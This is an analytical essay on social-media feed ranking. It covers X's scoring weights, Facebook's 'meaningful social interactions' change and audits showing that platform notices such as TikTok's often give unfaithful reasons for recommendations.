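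Small decisions can also add up to a trade-off that nobody approved. Suppose a platform accepts any change that raises return visits and lowers user satisfaction by no more than 0.1 per cent. Ten such changes can lower satisfaction by about 1 per cent, a drop that the people who approved them might have refused in a single proposal.

Because a platform is always running tests, it operates several slightly different systems at once. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the 2025 code reads its settings while running and that these settings can differ between experiment groups. They also found an option to add random noise to the ranking weights. Bessi found named experimental versions of the ranking model in the May code, along with switches to move traffic between them and a separate model for people with little history. Antipov notes that some settings of the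 lift for new authors also depend on the experiment group.

Two people with identical histories could therefore see different feeds because chance put them in different groups. The August code can also assign each pair of post and viewer to one of 100 fixed buckets and withhold a chosen percentage of these pairs for an experiment. The percentage is zero by default, but if X set it to five, some readers would miss a post only because of the bucket number.

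### Proxies and the data they produce

Even a complete list of what the company measures would not fully describe what it wants. For example, the model may correctly predict that a user will reply to a post, but the reply may be furious, which may not be what the company wanted.

Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, points out in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people respond to some posts because they agree and to others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both responses as a sign that they want more. The article describes a study he co-wrote, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which found that X's feed favoured posts at odds with users' stated values.

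Engineers often respond to a bad proxy by adding another. Mick found a rule in the December code, written but switched off, against what X calls "negativity". It would take 70 per cent off a stranger's post whose reposts exceeded 7 per cent of its likes, or whose links people clicked unusually often. A post about a missing child could also draw many reposts and few likes, because people want to spread it but may feel odd about liking it.

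The model then learns from reactions to the feed it helped choose. For example, a reader might have a 10 per cent chance of liking any football post and the same chance of liking any gardening post. The model starts with estimates of 6 per cent for football and 5 per cent for gardening, and only football posts score high enough to appear. After retraining on the reader's reactions, the football estimate rises to 10 per cent, but the gardening estimate stays at 5 per cent because the reader never had a gardening post to like. The records now look like strong evidence that the reader prefers football, and they would look the same if the reader really did.

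This loop runs at two speeds. Retraining changes the model's parameters, but the system also uses a person's recent actions in each new request, so a few replies to political posts can change the next set of candidates before any retraining. Occasionally ranking an unfamiliar post higher counteracts the loop, because it produces reactions to posts that the model would not otherwise have selected. X's August code includes a more elaborate version, off by default, that samples from the range of plausible like rates for each new post and tries the most promising post.

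Creators adapt as well. After X gave copied links a weight of 20, creators had a reason to ask readers to copy the link, and Mick reports that the code now names a check for "copy link bait". Franck and Peitz distinguish two ways to predict the effect of a different recommendation rule. One holds the behaviour of businesses on the platform fixed, and the other lets them change their prices, join or leave in response. The two can give opposite answers about whether a practice does harm, they note. On a feed, people respond by changing what they post instead of their prices, so a weight that favours useful posts in this month's data may favour imitations of them six months later.

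### From written rules to learned ones

Older versions of X's system had some preferences written explicitly in the code. Bekavac and Mayer show that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid Blue checkmark by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Anybody who read those lines could tell what the system did and roughly whom it was meant to favour. In the 2025 code, these boosts no longer run. The ranking model receives the checkmark as one of many inputs and can raise or lower a post's score because of it, by an amount the release does not show.

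The 2026 model works from people's past actions. By Bessi's account, it assigns each user, post and author several rows in a large table and adds up the learned numbers in those rows. Many accounts can share a row, so no row stands for one author. Bessi also says the model gets no description of what a post is about, which X leaves to separate classifiers. Nothing in the ranking model corresponds to the word "football", though "Because you like football" could be a fair summary of a reader's history.

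Bessi found that engineers still decide which facts the model receives, such as an estimate of how far the reader and the author follow the same accounts, so X overstates the change when it says that hand-made features have gone. The weighted sum also remains. Bessi had expected a learned model to replace it, but found 22 hand-weighted predictions in the May code, along with an experimental service that seemed to be testing such a replacement. If X adopted the replacement, the value of a reply relative to a like would depend on learned parameters, and nobody could read it from a list.

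Language models seem to let engineers state a goal again, by writing it as an instruction. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company is working on merging language models with its recommender systems. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tried this on YouTube. They took viewing histories from 97 Americans, used automated accounts to reconstruct the 30 videos YouTube would have suggested after each history, and had three language models reorder the suggestions.

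When the models were told only to match a person's history, their suggestions became more relevant and politically narrower. For people who had already watched conspiracy or extremist videos, two of the three models moved more such material up the list. The third, given the same instruction, did not. It also refused most openly partisan requests, and the researchers attributed the difference to its built-in safeguards. Adding a request for variety and less extreme material reduced the problem on all three models, and the lists were still more relevant than YouTube's own order. A language model also labelled the problematic videos, and in a check, 38 per cent of the videos it flagged were false alarms, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

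The instruction was short, public and in plain English, but it did not determine what the system would do. Ghasemian and colleagues also tested whether a video's topic or its political side influenced the models more. Topic mattered more for abortion and immigration, while political side mattered more for elections, a difference nobody had asked for.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose the goal instead. A language model labelled posts from people's own X feeds for 19 basic human values, such as caring, achievement and pleasure, and people set how much each value should count. The resulting order was almost unrelated to X's. Kendall's tau between the two averaged 0.06, on a scale where 1 means that two lists agree on the order of every pair of posts and −1 that they disagree on every pair. The two lists therefore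 agreed on about 53 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

In blind tests, people could tell the feed based on their values from the original. They did this less well as they combined more values, though the decline levelled off. They had chosen these values themselves minutes earlier, using labelled controls. People trying to recognise the goals behind a commercial feed have none of these advantages.

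### Is it all engagement?

A common objection is that the system does have a single goal, engagement. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X's system put engagement "above all else". This view has considerable support. Almost every positive weight in the formula is for a reaction, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite studies in which feeds ranked by engagement kept more users than chronological ones. The later steps can also serve engagement, since variety prevents boredom, a first audience keeps new authors posting, and people who see fewer posts they want to report are less likely to leave.

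Engagement covers several kinds of reaction. Suppose post A is more likely to make the reader copy its link, and post B is more likely to draw a reply. "Maximise engagement" doesn't determine which ranks higher until somebody decides how many replies count for as much as one copied link. A report is also a reaction, and nothing in that goal implies that it should count against a post. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, told 404 Media that X's feed is optimised for engagement, then immediately distinguished between types of engagement. The goal rules out some feeds, such as one built mainly to inform people, but it leaves open most of the choices that set the order of posts.

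A better version of the claim is that the single goal is *J*, the measure behind the experiments, and that *J* is long-run revenue. This could be true, and records of past tests could support it by showing that the company accepted changes when they raised expected revenue and dropped them when they did not, even where safety, users' satisfaction or the owner's opinions favored the opposite decision. A change that the company kept despite a known and lasting loss would count against it. The filter for Brazilian elections does not settle the question, because obeying the law also avoids fines. But explaining every apparent exception as good for long-run revenue makes the claim impossible to refute, and it then no longer helps to predict which post comes first.

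The order of a list cannot settle the question either. Franck and Peitz show this with a shop that ranks products by *v* − *αp*, where *v* is how much the product is worth to the buyer, *p* is its price and *α* is a number the shop chooses. Suppose the shop's real aim is to give a weight of *λ* to the buyer's gain, *v* − *p*, and 1 − *λ* to the seller's, *p* − *c*, where *c* is now the seller's cost and is the same for every product. Then

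λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c) = λv − (2λ − 1)p − (1 − λ)c

The last term is the same for every product, so it does not affect the order. Dividing the rest by *λ* gives *v* − *αp*, with *α* = 2 − 1/*λ*. If buyers and sellers count equally, *λ* is 1/2 and *α* is 0, so price does not affect the ranking. The shop can then truthfully say that it ranks products purely by how well they suit the customer, and a critic can truthfully say that the same ranking gives sellers' profits as much weight as customers' savings.

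A company with a single goal might also fail to build a system that pursues it consistently. X's variety step chooses a good set of posts, the safety check then removes some of them, and the system fills the gaps from its spare posts without rerunning the variety step. The program that places advertisements then rearranges the result by separate criteria. Each step may have improved revenue when X tested it, but the final feed is not the best one by the company's standard or by that of any single step.

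## Explaining what a system does and explaining why

People can still explain a feed that has no single goal, but they first have to decide what they are explaining. Someone who asks "Why did I see this?" may want to know what caused the post to appear, what the system favours in general, why its designers built it that way, or whether they should have. The table separates these questions using the earlier posts A and B, where B ranked higher because the reader was slightly more likely to reply to it.

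| Question | A possible answer | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What put this post in front of this person? | The model gave B a 0.6 per cent chance of a reply, against 0.4 per cent for A | A record of that one request, and a rerun with something changed |
| What does the scoring formula reward in general? | A point of reply probability adds as much as ten points of like probability | The weights, together with typical predictions |
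| Why did people at the company choose those objectives and numbers? | In tests, more people came back with a reply weight of 5 than with 4 or 6 | Design documents, test results, minutes, testimony |
| Is that choice defensible? | No, because it brings people more quarrels than they want | Measured effects on people, and a stated standard for judging them |

An accurate explanation can fail to answer the question a person is asking. "You often reply to posts like this" may correctly explain why a post appeared in a feed, but it won't satisfy a person who asks why anyone would design an app that keeps starting arguments.

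An investigator who wants to know why someone was shown a post needs the candidates, predictions, settings and experiment group for that specific request. Published code contains none of these. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter could not include its trained models in the 2023 release without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not use the code to work out why Twitter had recommended a particular tweet.

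Code is more useful for learning what the formula rewards, although the same weights can order two people's feeds very differently. The code Twitter released in 2023 didn't include the weights. Twitter changed them so often that it stored them elsewhere and had to publish them separately.

Code mostly omits the reasons for a choice, such as why a number is multiplied by 5, because a computer can run the code without them. Some of the comments that programmers leave for one another do give reasons. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a comment above X's filter for the Brazilian elections quotes the relevant statute.

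Code can also contain evidence of why a system works as it does. Twitter's 2023 code release included a program that counted how often the feed served tweets from particular groups of users. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out that if Twitter checked these counts for balance between the parties before launching a change, the check could affect which safety features reached the public. But the program did not show how anyone used the counts, and Twitter soon deleted it.

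Researchers sometimes use "why" to mean only the mechanism. Bekavac and Mayer, for example, write that tests from outside can show that a system behaves in a certain way but not why, a gap that code audits could fill. An auditor who found a line of code halving the score of every post with a link would know, in this sense, why such posts do badly, but not whether the company wanted to fight spam or to stop people leaving the app.

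The motives behind a choice do little to show whether it is defensible. A weight can do good or harm whether someone picked it purely for revenue or to bring friends together. Motives matter more for deciding whether to trust the same people with the next change.

### Explanations and justifications

Some answers to "Why did I see this?" do not describe anything that happened in the system. *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) distinguishes an explanation, which honestly describes the mechanism behind a recommendation, from a justification, which gives a plausible reason why the person may like the item. If X shows someone a football post to test a new author, "Because you like football" is a justification, even if the person does like football. A justification in this sense also does not show that the company's choice was right.

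A company may have several purposes in offering either kind of account. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff, two researchers on recommender systems, drew up the list of purposes that the field generally uses:

- transparency: explain how the system works
- scrutability: let users tell the system it is wrong
- trust: increase users' confidence in the system
- effectiveness: help users make good decisions
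- efficiency: help users decide faster
- persuasiveness: convince users to try or buy the item
- satisfaction: make the system easier or more enjoyable to use

Transparency requires a true account of the mechanism. Scrutability also requires this to some extent, since users can't correct an assumption they can't see. A text can meet the other goals of explanation without describing the mechanism.

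Balog and Radlinski, who both worked at Google, tested how the seven goals relate to one another. They asked 240 people which films they liked and disliked. Then 702 paid online workers chose films for these people from short lists, as if for a friend about to board a plane, and wrote a few sentences aimed at one of the goals. Other workers voted for the best texts. Of those 240 people, 107 gave usable ratings, scoring each text from 1 to 4 on all seven goals. For comparison, they also rated films presented with a synopsis from a search engine, which contained nothing about the participant.

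When participants judged one film at a time, the synopsis scored 3.24 for trust, just below the best score of 3.25, but 2.76 for transparency, the lowest of all. People therefore trusted a recommendation about as much when the text gave no reason for it. The texts that workers wrote to build trust scored lowest on trust. In a second version, where participants judged three films together, the synopsis scored highest for trust, but its shortfall in transparency was small enough to be due to chance. Each average comes from only about 30 sets of ratings, so small differences mean little.

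Ratings for trust and persuasiveness tended to move together, while ratings for transparency were less closely tied to either. A company that judged its explanations by how much users trusted them, or how often they clicked, could improve both figures without helping anyone understand the system. Platforms run this risk with the notices they attach to posts.

The study's participants rated whether a text helped them understand what the recommendation was based on, so a fluent but false explanation could score 4 out of 4. Most surveys of this kind have the same limitation. Balog and Radlinski tried to avoid it by having the same worker choose the film and explain the choice, assuming that people's accounts of their own choices are genuine.

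### Why this post rather than another

An accurate account of the mechanism can be far too long to read. One way to shorten it without misleading readers comes from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*, Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues start from Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences. Miller concluded that people who ask "Why P?" usually mean "Why P rather than Q?" He calls P the fact and Q the foil. The foil determines what counts as an answer, though people often leave it unstated.

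The explanation for a football post at the top of someone's feed depends on the foil, the alternative it is compared with. If the foil is a gardening post, the explanation may be that the person has liked many football posts. If it is another football post, that history doesn't explain why this one ranked higher, but the fact that the post's author follows the person back might. If the foil is the same post lower down, an advertisement may have moved it.

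A contrastive explanation is shorter because it leaves out whatever the fact and the foil share, such as likes in the comparison of posts A and B.

Varasteh and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary music service. Sarah wonders why it recommended one song by her favourite band and not another that she already loves. The explanation she receives is that 85 per cent of the listeners most like her have played the first song and only 10 per cent have played the second. To give this explanation, the program needs access to the steps of the original calculation, and a plausible story about Sarah's taste would not be enough.

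Varasteh and colleagues list nine kinds of contrastive question, three from the people who receive recommendations and six from those who supply the items. A musician might ask why one of their songs is doing better than another, or why the service recommends a song to one group of listeners but not another. The list leaves out questions such as "Why did that user get this song when I did not?", because the answer would reveal something about the other user.

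On a social feed, a foil is hard to find. Sarah knows the band's other songs, but a person scrolling through X rarely knows which post narrowly missed being shown. Varasteh and colleagues describe the same problem with restaurants in an unfamiliar city. The company could supply a foil, but it could also choose one that makes its recommendation look good. For example, "We showed you this instead of spam" is true but leaves out every post the reader might have preferred.

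### Why the rules exist

Comparing posts will not reveal why the reply weight is 5 rather than 3. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas describe the general problem by separating two complaints about machine learning. A model is inscrutable if people cannot grasp the rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. It is nonintuitive if people can grasp a rule but cannot see why it makes sense. Many legal and technical remedies address only the first complaint. For example, a person can quickly understand that X gives copying a link a weight of 20 without knowing why it does so.

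People tend to accept such a rule if they can think of a sensible story behind it. Selbst and Barocas consider this a poor test. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, so a good rule may have no obvious story behind it. People may also find an attractive story for a bad rule.

X's visibility rules show how easy it is to think of a reason for a design. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts 26 checks that apply to posts by strangers but not to posts by accounts the reader follows. The blog offers a convincing reason. Some of these checks are broad and wrongly flag more posts, and these mistakes do more damage when they hide a post from somebody the reader chose to follow. But X might also have noticed that followers complain when posts go missing, whereas nobody misses a stranger's post, and that motive would produce the same 26 exemptions.

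Selbst and Barocas argue that to learn why a model's rules are what they are, people need an account of how the developers built the model as well as an account of the model itself. The account of its development would include the problem the developers set out to solve, the alternatives they tried and the trade-offs they accepted.

A company that expects outsiders to read such records may write them for show or leave out anything awkward. Many settings were also chosen only because they did best in a test. Even that is informative if the company states what the test measured, because somebody chose that measure and can defend the choice.

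### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Records of this kind have become public for one large change. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) by promoting posts that led friends and family to talk to each other. News and videos that people consumed passively would become less prominent. Zuckerberg gave users' well-being as the reason and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook as a result.

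The numbers became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked many internal documents. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported the main points in the company's system.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

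Facebook adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. These were points per action, unlike the weights in X's formula. Facebook used the total, MSI, to measure whether the change was succeeding, and arranged the feed to maximize it. MSI was therefore *J*, the measure by which a company judges its experiments.

The documents also showed that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and that Facebook wanted to reverse the decline and get people to post more of their own material. Zuckerberg's concern for well-being may still have been sincere, since a company can want people to talk more for their own good as well as its own. But someone who knew only the announcement would have missed this other motive, which mattered inside the company.

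Employees soon doubted that the change was working as announced. Hagey and Horwitz quote internal research which found that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties in Europe told Facebook that the new feed rewarded attacks. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the algorithm. The team had an interest in blaming Facebook, but it also knew why it had changed its own posts.

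Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook changed the weight of the angry emoji several times. In 2017 the company weighted every emoji reaction at five times a like, because posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged. It lowered the figure to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut anger to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes. Its researchers then found that people saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

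The most revealing document concerns a staff proposal, which Facebook did not fully adopt, to remove a boost for posts that seemed likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already removed the boost for political and health content, and in April 2020 it was considering whether to go further. An employee's note on Zuckerberg's response read: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

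This note records what the company would have done under different conditions, which released code could not show. But its interpretation depends on whether MSI points really measured meaningful interaction. If they did, refusing to lower the total was faithful to the 2018 announcement. If they had become a poor proxy, as the research on reshares suggested, the company was putting the number ahead of the interaction it was meant to measure.

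The leaked documents have limits as evidence. Haugen chose what to copy, and the note is one employee's summary of another person's view. A user could not learn from any of the documents why a particular angry post had appeared in their feed.

### X's boost for mutual follows

Unlike in the Facebook case, X published the mechanism behind its 2026 boost for people who follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the boost as the only change that X's August release documents from beginning to end. The boost adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other. A post must meet three conditions in all, or the weight stays at 5.

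The description is precise enough to support predictions. Suppose the reader and post A's author follow each other, but post B's author does not follow the reader back. A's reply term rises from 0.02 to 0.08, which raises its score from 0.0503 to 0.1103, about twice B's 0.0543. If the reader had a one in ten thousand chance of replying to A, the boost would add only 0.0015. X is therefore promoting friends' posts that the model predicts the reader will reply to, and a friend's holiday photograph that is unlikely to get a reply gains very little.

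All this describes what the boost does. The blogger interprets it as "a bet on conversation" but does not report any reason X's own note may give. The known reasons come from Nikita Bier, who was X's head of product when the change began. Hutchinson (2026) quotes his 13 July announcement in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. Bier said X had noticed that data on mutual follows was "missing from the algo", so friends appeared less often in people's replies and the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". He also expected the boost to help groups form around shared interests.

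The headline of Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) shows how easy the announcement was to misread. A reader who relied on the headline would wrongly expect X to rank a friend's reply higher under a stranger's post. The August code, as the blog describes it, excludes replies from the boost. Bier's reason fits the code only indirectly. If more of a person's friends see a post, more of the people who reply to it will be friends.

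In August, Bier, who had left the job by then, gave another reason. He was responding to a 404 Media report on the study by Epstein and colleagues, which linked replies to the spread of posts that clash with users' values. Bier wrote that X no longer favoured replies in this way. The reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait, he wrote, because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. X had therefore given the predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which he said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

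Parts of this can be compared with the code. Adding 15 to 5 multiplies the weight by four, not by fifteen. The boost raises friends' posts above strangers' posts without lowering any stranger's score, so it should do little for someone with few mutual follows. It also promotes a friend's post that is likely to provoke an angry reply. A tenfold drop in ragebait is possible, but Bier did not say how X had defined or measured it.

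The two reasons are compatible, but Bier described repairing an oversight in July and correcting a known fault in August, when he was replying to bad publicity. A proposal or test plan from before 13 July could show which problem the team had in mind. It would favour the July account if the team judged its test by how many friends replied to each other, and the August account if the team tracked angry replies.

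The published numbers have changed since then. In early December, Mick still put the boosted reply weight at 20, but the like weight had risen. One point of reply probability on a friend's original post therefore counted as much as about 28 points of like probability, down from 40 in August. Readers can still check this description of what the system does, but the reason for it is as uncertain as before.

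### A standard for honest explanations

These cases suggest that an honest explanation needs to include the reasons for a post's position, a change that would alter it, and what remains unexplained. X could truthfully attach this notice to post A in the last example: "This post is above the next one because you and its author follow each other and our model predicts you might reply. If the author stopped following you, this post would be below the next one. This notice does not explain how the model estimates your chance of replying or why we favour mutual follows."

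The notice is faithful because it names the factors that decided the order. It is also clearly an explanation of why this post ranked above the next one. "We show you what matters to you" is ambiguous, because a reader could take it as a description of the formula, a statement of the company's purpose or a claim that the purpose is a good one.

The notice also includes a prediction of what would happen if something changed, which others could test to catch a false explanation. In the example, removing the mutual follow would lower A's score from 0.1103 to 0.0503, just below B's. A reader could not test this properly by asking the author to unfollow them, because the candidates and predictions would have changed by the time the feed reloaded. The company could test it by rerunning the original request with only the mutual follow removed.

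We can also make predictions from a company's stated reasons. If X introduced the boost to reduce ragebait and ragebait does not fall, X should be willing to withdraw or redesign the boost. A stated purpose explains very little if it is compatible with anything the company might do next.

Finally, the notice states what it leaves out. No explanation can list everything it omits, and trying to do so would make it unreadable. A workable rule is to mention any omission that would change the listener's answer to the question they asked. For example, if an advertisement moved the post, a notice about the post's score has to mention the advertisement, but it can leave out the number of parameters in the model.

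Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, whose minds are also opaque. A newspaper editor who puts a story on the front page can say that it seemed important, and readers do not ask for a list of the stories it displaced.

People can also give unfaithful explanations without intending to deceive. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. This weakens Balog and Radlinski's assumption that people can give a genuine account of why they chose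 a film.

The objection would succeed against a demand for complete explanations, but it has less force against a demand that even partial explanations be true, which people do make of one another. An editor who ran a story because its subject was an advertiser, but told readers it ran because it was important, would have misled them. When the stakes are high, people also ask for more than a brief reason. Judges write opinions that other judges can overturn, and doctors keep notes that colleagues can check.

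A platform that keeps a ranking's inputs can also rerun the ranking with one of them changed, as often as it likes. Researchers can't repeat the stocking experiment this way, because they can't erase the shoppers' memories before reversing the order. Since a platform can produce a more exact account much more easily than a shopper can, it makes sense to ask for one, although a reader may not want one for every post.

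People chose the reply weight and decided to keep the boost, so asking why they did so means asking about human decisions. Companies already explain such decisions to their own managers in proposals, test reports and minutes.

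## Explanations and controls shown to users

Users get much shorter explanations than managers do. On most platforms, they can open a menu beside a post or an advertisement and find a line such as "Because you watched a similar video" or "This advertiser wants to reach people aged 25 to 40". The line sometimes comes with a button for hiding the post.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, found 210 cues of 74 distinct types in the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They use "cue" for any part of the interface that gives a reason or source for an algorithmic decision, leads to more information about it, or lets the user act on it.

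| Subject of the cue | Cues | Visible beside the post or advertisement | Leads to a record users can check | Offers a way to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and ranking | 114 | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Advertising | 67 | 36% | 25% | 0% |
| Moderation and integrity | 29 | 14% | 14% | 31% |

A record here means a history, a log or a public archive, such as a searchable library of advertisements. More than half the cues (114) concerned ranking, but only 10 of these were visible on the post itself. A typical cue in a post's menu took two taps to reach, one in the settings took four, and one in the help pages took five. Across all three subjects, 41 per cent of the cues gave a reason and 13 per cent described a mechanism.

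These counts are a snapshot, since apps differ by region, account and experiment group. Guo and Wei measured how rarely a user could find out whether the reasons were true, and did not judge this themselves.

### How a notice gets its reason

Companies seldom publish the program that writes these notices, but the repeated wording suggests that most come from templates. Such a program would have a list of sentences, each with a condition, and a rule for choosing among those whose conditions are met. The only condition for "Because you follow this account" would be that the person follows the account. If the program uses no information from the ranking, its notice is only a justification, even when the person follows the account.

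Even a program that read the whole score could not fit it into one line. Suppose, with invented figures, that a post beats the next one by 0.010. It gains 0.005 from a higher chance of a reply and 0.002 from each of twenty other predictions, and it loses 0.001 on each of thirty-five more:

0.005 + 20 × 0.002 − 35 × 0.001 = 0.010

The notice "You often reply to posts like this" refers to the largest term in the 0.045 difference in the post's favour. If the reader became equally likely to reply to both posts, the first would still lead by 0.005. That influence is real, but a reader who acted on the notice could find the posts in the same order as before.

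X makes a similar point about its ranking on its help centre page *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*: "No one signal is used in isolation". A one-line explanation works better for filters such as muted words. It should also work fairly well for advertisements, because the platform has a record of the audience the advertiser picked from a menu.

### Checking the reasons

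In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested Facebook's ad explanations by buying ads aimed at volunteers. They compared the targeting criteria they had chosen with the explanations the volunteers received. Privacy International, in its summary of the same title, called the explanations "frequently incomplete and sometimes misleading".

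Apart from basics such as age and location, a notice named at most one of the advertiser's criteria, generally the one that the most users met. If an advertiser targeted mobile phone users interested in a rare disease, the notice would mention the phone. That rule conceals the criterion a person would most want to know about, and a dishonest advertiser could add a common criterion to hide a sensitive one. Some notices also contained errors. According to Quartz, an explanation could mention a location even when the researchers had not specified one.

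Advertisers have since handed more of the targeting to Meta's own models, partly because new privacy rules limit the data they can use. This makes even a complete list of the advertiser's criteria less informative, because the criteria only determine who is eligible to see an advertisement. A model then selects among the eligible people for reasons the advertiser doesn't know either.

Outsiders have no record of the true reasons a platform recommends an ordinary post or video. TikTok announced a tool to explain why it had recommended a particular video. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* described this as a welcome but limited step, with explanations about as narrow as those attached to advertisements. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tested the tool using automated accounts, often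 called sock puppets, with a record of everything each account had done. The study compared TikTok's reasons with this record and with data about the videos.

One of the researchers' accounts had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos recommended to it. The program that generated these explanations can't have been using the account's comment history correctly. Perhaps it used a template meant for something broader, such as comments by people with similar tastes, but a user has no way to guess that.

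The test catches only reasons that rest on a false claim. The notice "You watched similar videos" would have passed whether or not watching had influenced the recommendation. The true share of unfaithful explanations for that account could therefore be well above 34 per cent. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that watching a video affected later recommendations more than any other action tested, and that the effect was stronger if the account watched for longer or more than once. So even for someone who does comment, a notice about comments may leave out the bigger influence.

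Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These may well be true, but they can't explain why one video appeared instead of another.

The 2024 figure is still the best available evidence on the accuracy of TikTok's notices, because newer studies cover where platforms put notices and how people feel about them. But the figure is already old for a system that changes this often, and TikTok may have corrected its notices since.

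### Feeling informed

An explanation can affect people even if it has no content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people at a copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without being given a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With twenty pages, 24 per cent agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none, and 42 per cent agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush.

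People seem to have examined the reason only when they had something to lose by agreeing. They have little to lose by looking at a single post in a feed, so a notice beside it may also reassure them without their examining it. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in a nutrition app and found that people trusted its recommendations about as much as they did with real explanations. Balog and Radlinski's film synopses, which gave no reason for the recommendation, also did well on trust.

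More detail does not steadily increase trust either. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied 103 students in an online course who had marked one another's essays. A program adjusted the marks, and the students received different amounts of explanation. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received a short account of how the adjustment worked. Their trust fell again if they also saw the raw marks from their classmates. The amount of explanation made little difference to students who got roughly the grade they expected.

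The short account produced the most trust, but that is not enough reason for platforms to stop there. Raw marks let students see how far their classmates disagreed, and a student who trusted the grade less after seeing them may have judged it more accurately. A company that chose the level of detail that produced the most trust would have withheld those marks.

In *Understanding the “Why”*, Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people descriptions of the explanations on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants generally found the explanations satisfactory, yet many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. These views are compatible because an explanation can be clear and pleasant to read but incomplete. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations higher, and this knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation.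 Alam and colleagues conclude that better design will not be enough without better-informed users. But the participants were judging invented situations, so even the best informed could not check a reason against their own history.

None of these ratings measures whether people can predict what the feed will do. A direct test would show two groups the same account's history, give only one group the notices, and ask both which of two videos came next. If the group with the notices were right 52% of the time and the other group 51%, the notices would have barely improved people's predictions, however highly people rated them.

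### The case for short notices

Platforms have good reasons to keep notices short. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who used Facebook for at least two hours a day. Participants wanted explanations mainly when something unfamiliar appeared. They preferred brief explanations without technical language, and wanted some control over what came next. Most had never seen such an explanation, so they were describing what they imagined they would like, but few would probably have asked for one with sixty weighted terms.

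Detail can also be unwelcome. Quartz's report on the Facebook study describes users who disliked "creepiness" and would rather be told that they saw an advertisement because they were loyal to a brand than be shown a list of their purchases. The same users wanted specific explanations, which leaves a narrow range of acceptable detail. Very precise notices would also help spammers.

These arguments justify leaving out detail, but they don't justify the TikTok notice, because "You watched similar videos" is no longer than "You commented on similar videos" and could at least have been true. A short notice can also link to a fuller record for the few people who want it, but Guo and Wei found such a link in only 8 of the 114 ranking cues. The best defence of a short notice is that it comes with a working button for removing unwanted posts, since someone who can remove them may not need to know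 why they appeared.

### Controls as a test

Controls also help to show whether an explanation is true. If a person sees cooking videos because they watched similar ones, they should see fewer when they watch fewer. If a control doesn't reduce the videos, the notice may still be true, since something else may be keeping them in the feed. But a notice explains little about the cause if people can't use it to predict how their own actions will change what they see.

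Nobody can watch the same feed twice. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) got around this problem on TikTok by copying accounts. They trained one automated account on a topic, recorded the messages its app sent to TikTok about what it had watched, and sent matching messages from new accounts. TikTok then treated the copies as if they had watched the same videos, and the researchers could make each copy behave differently.

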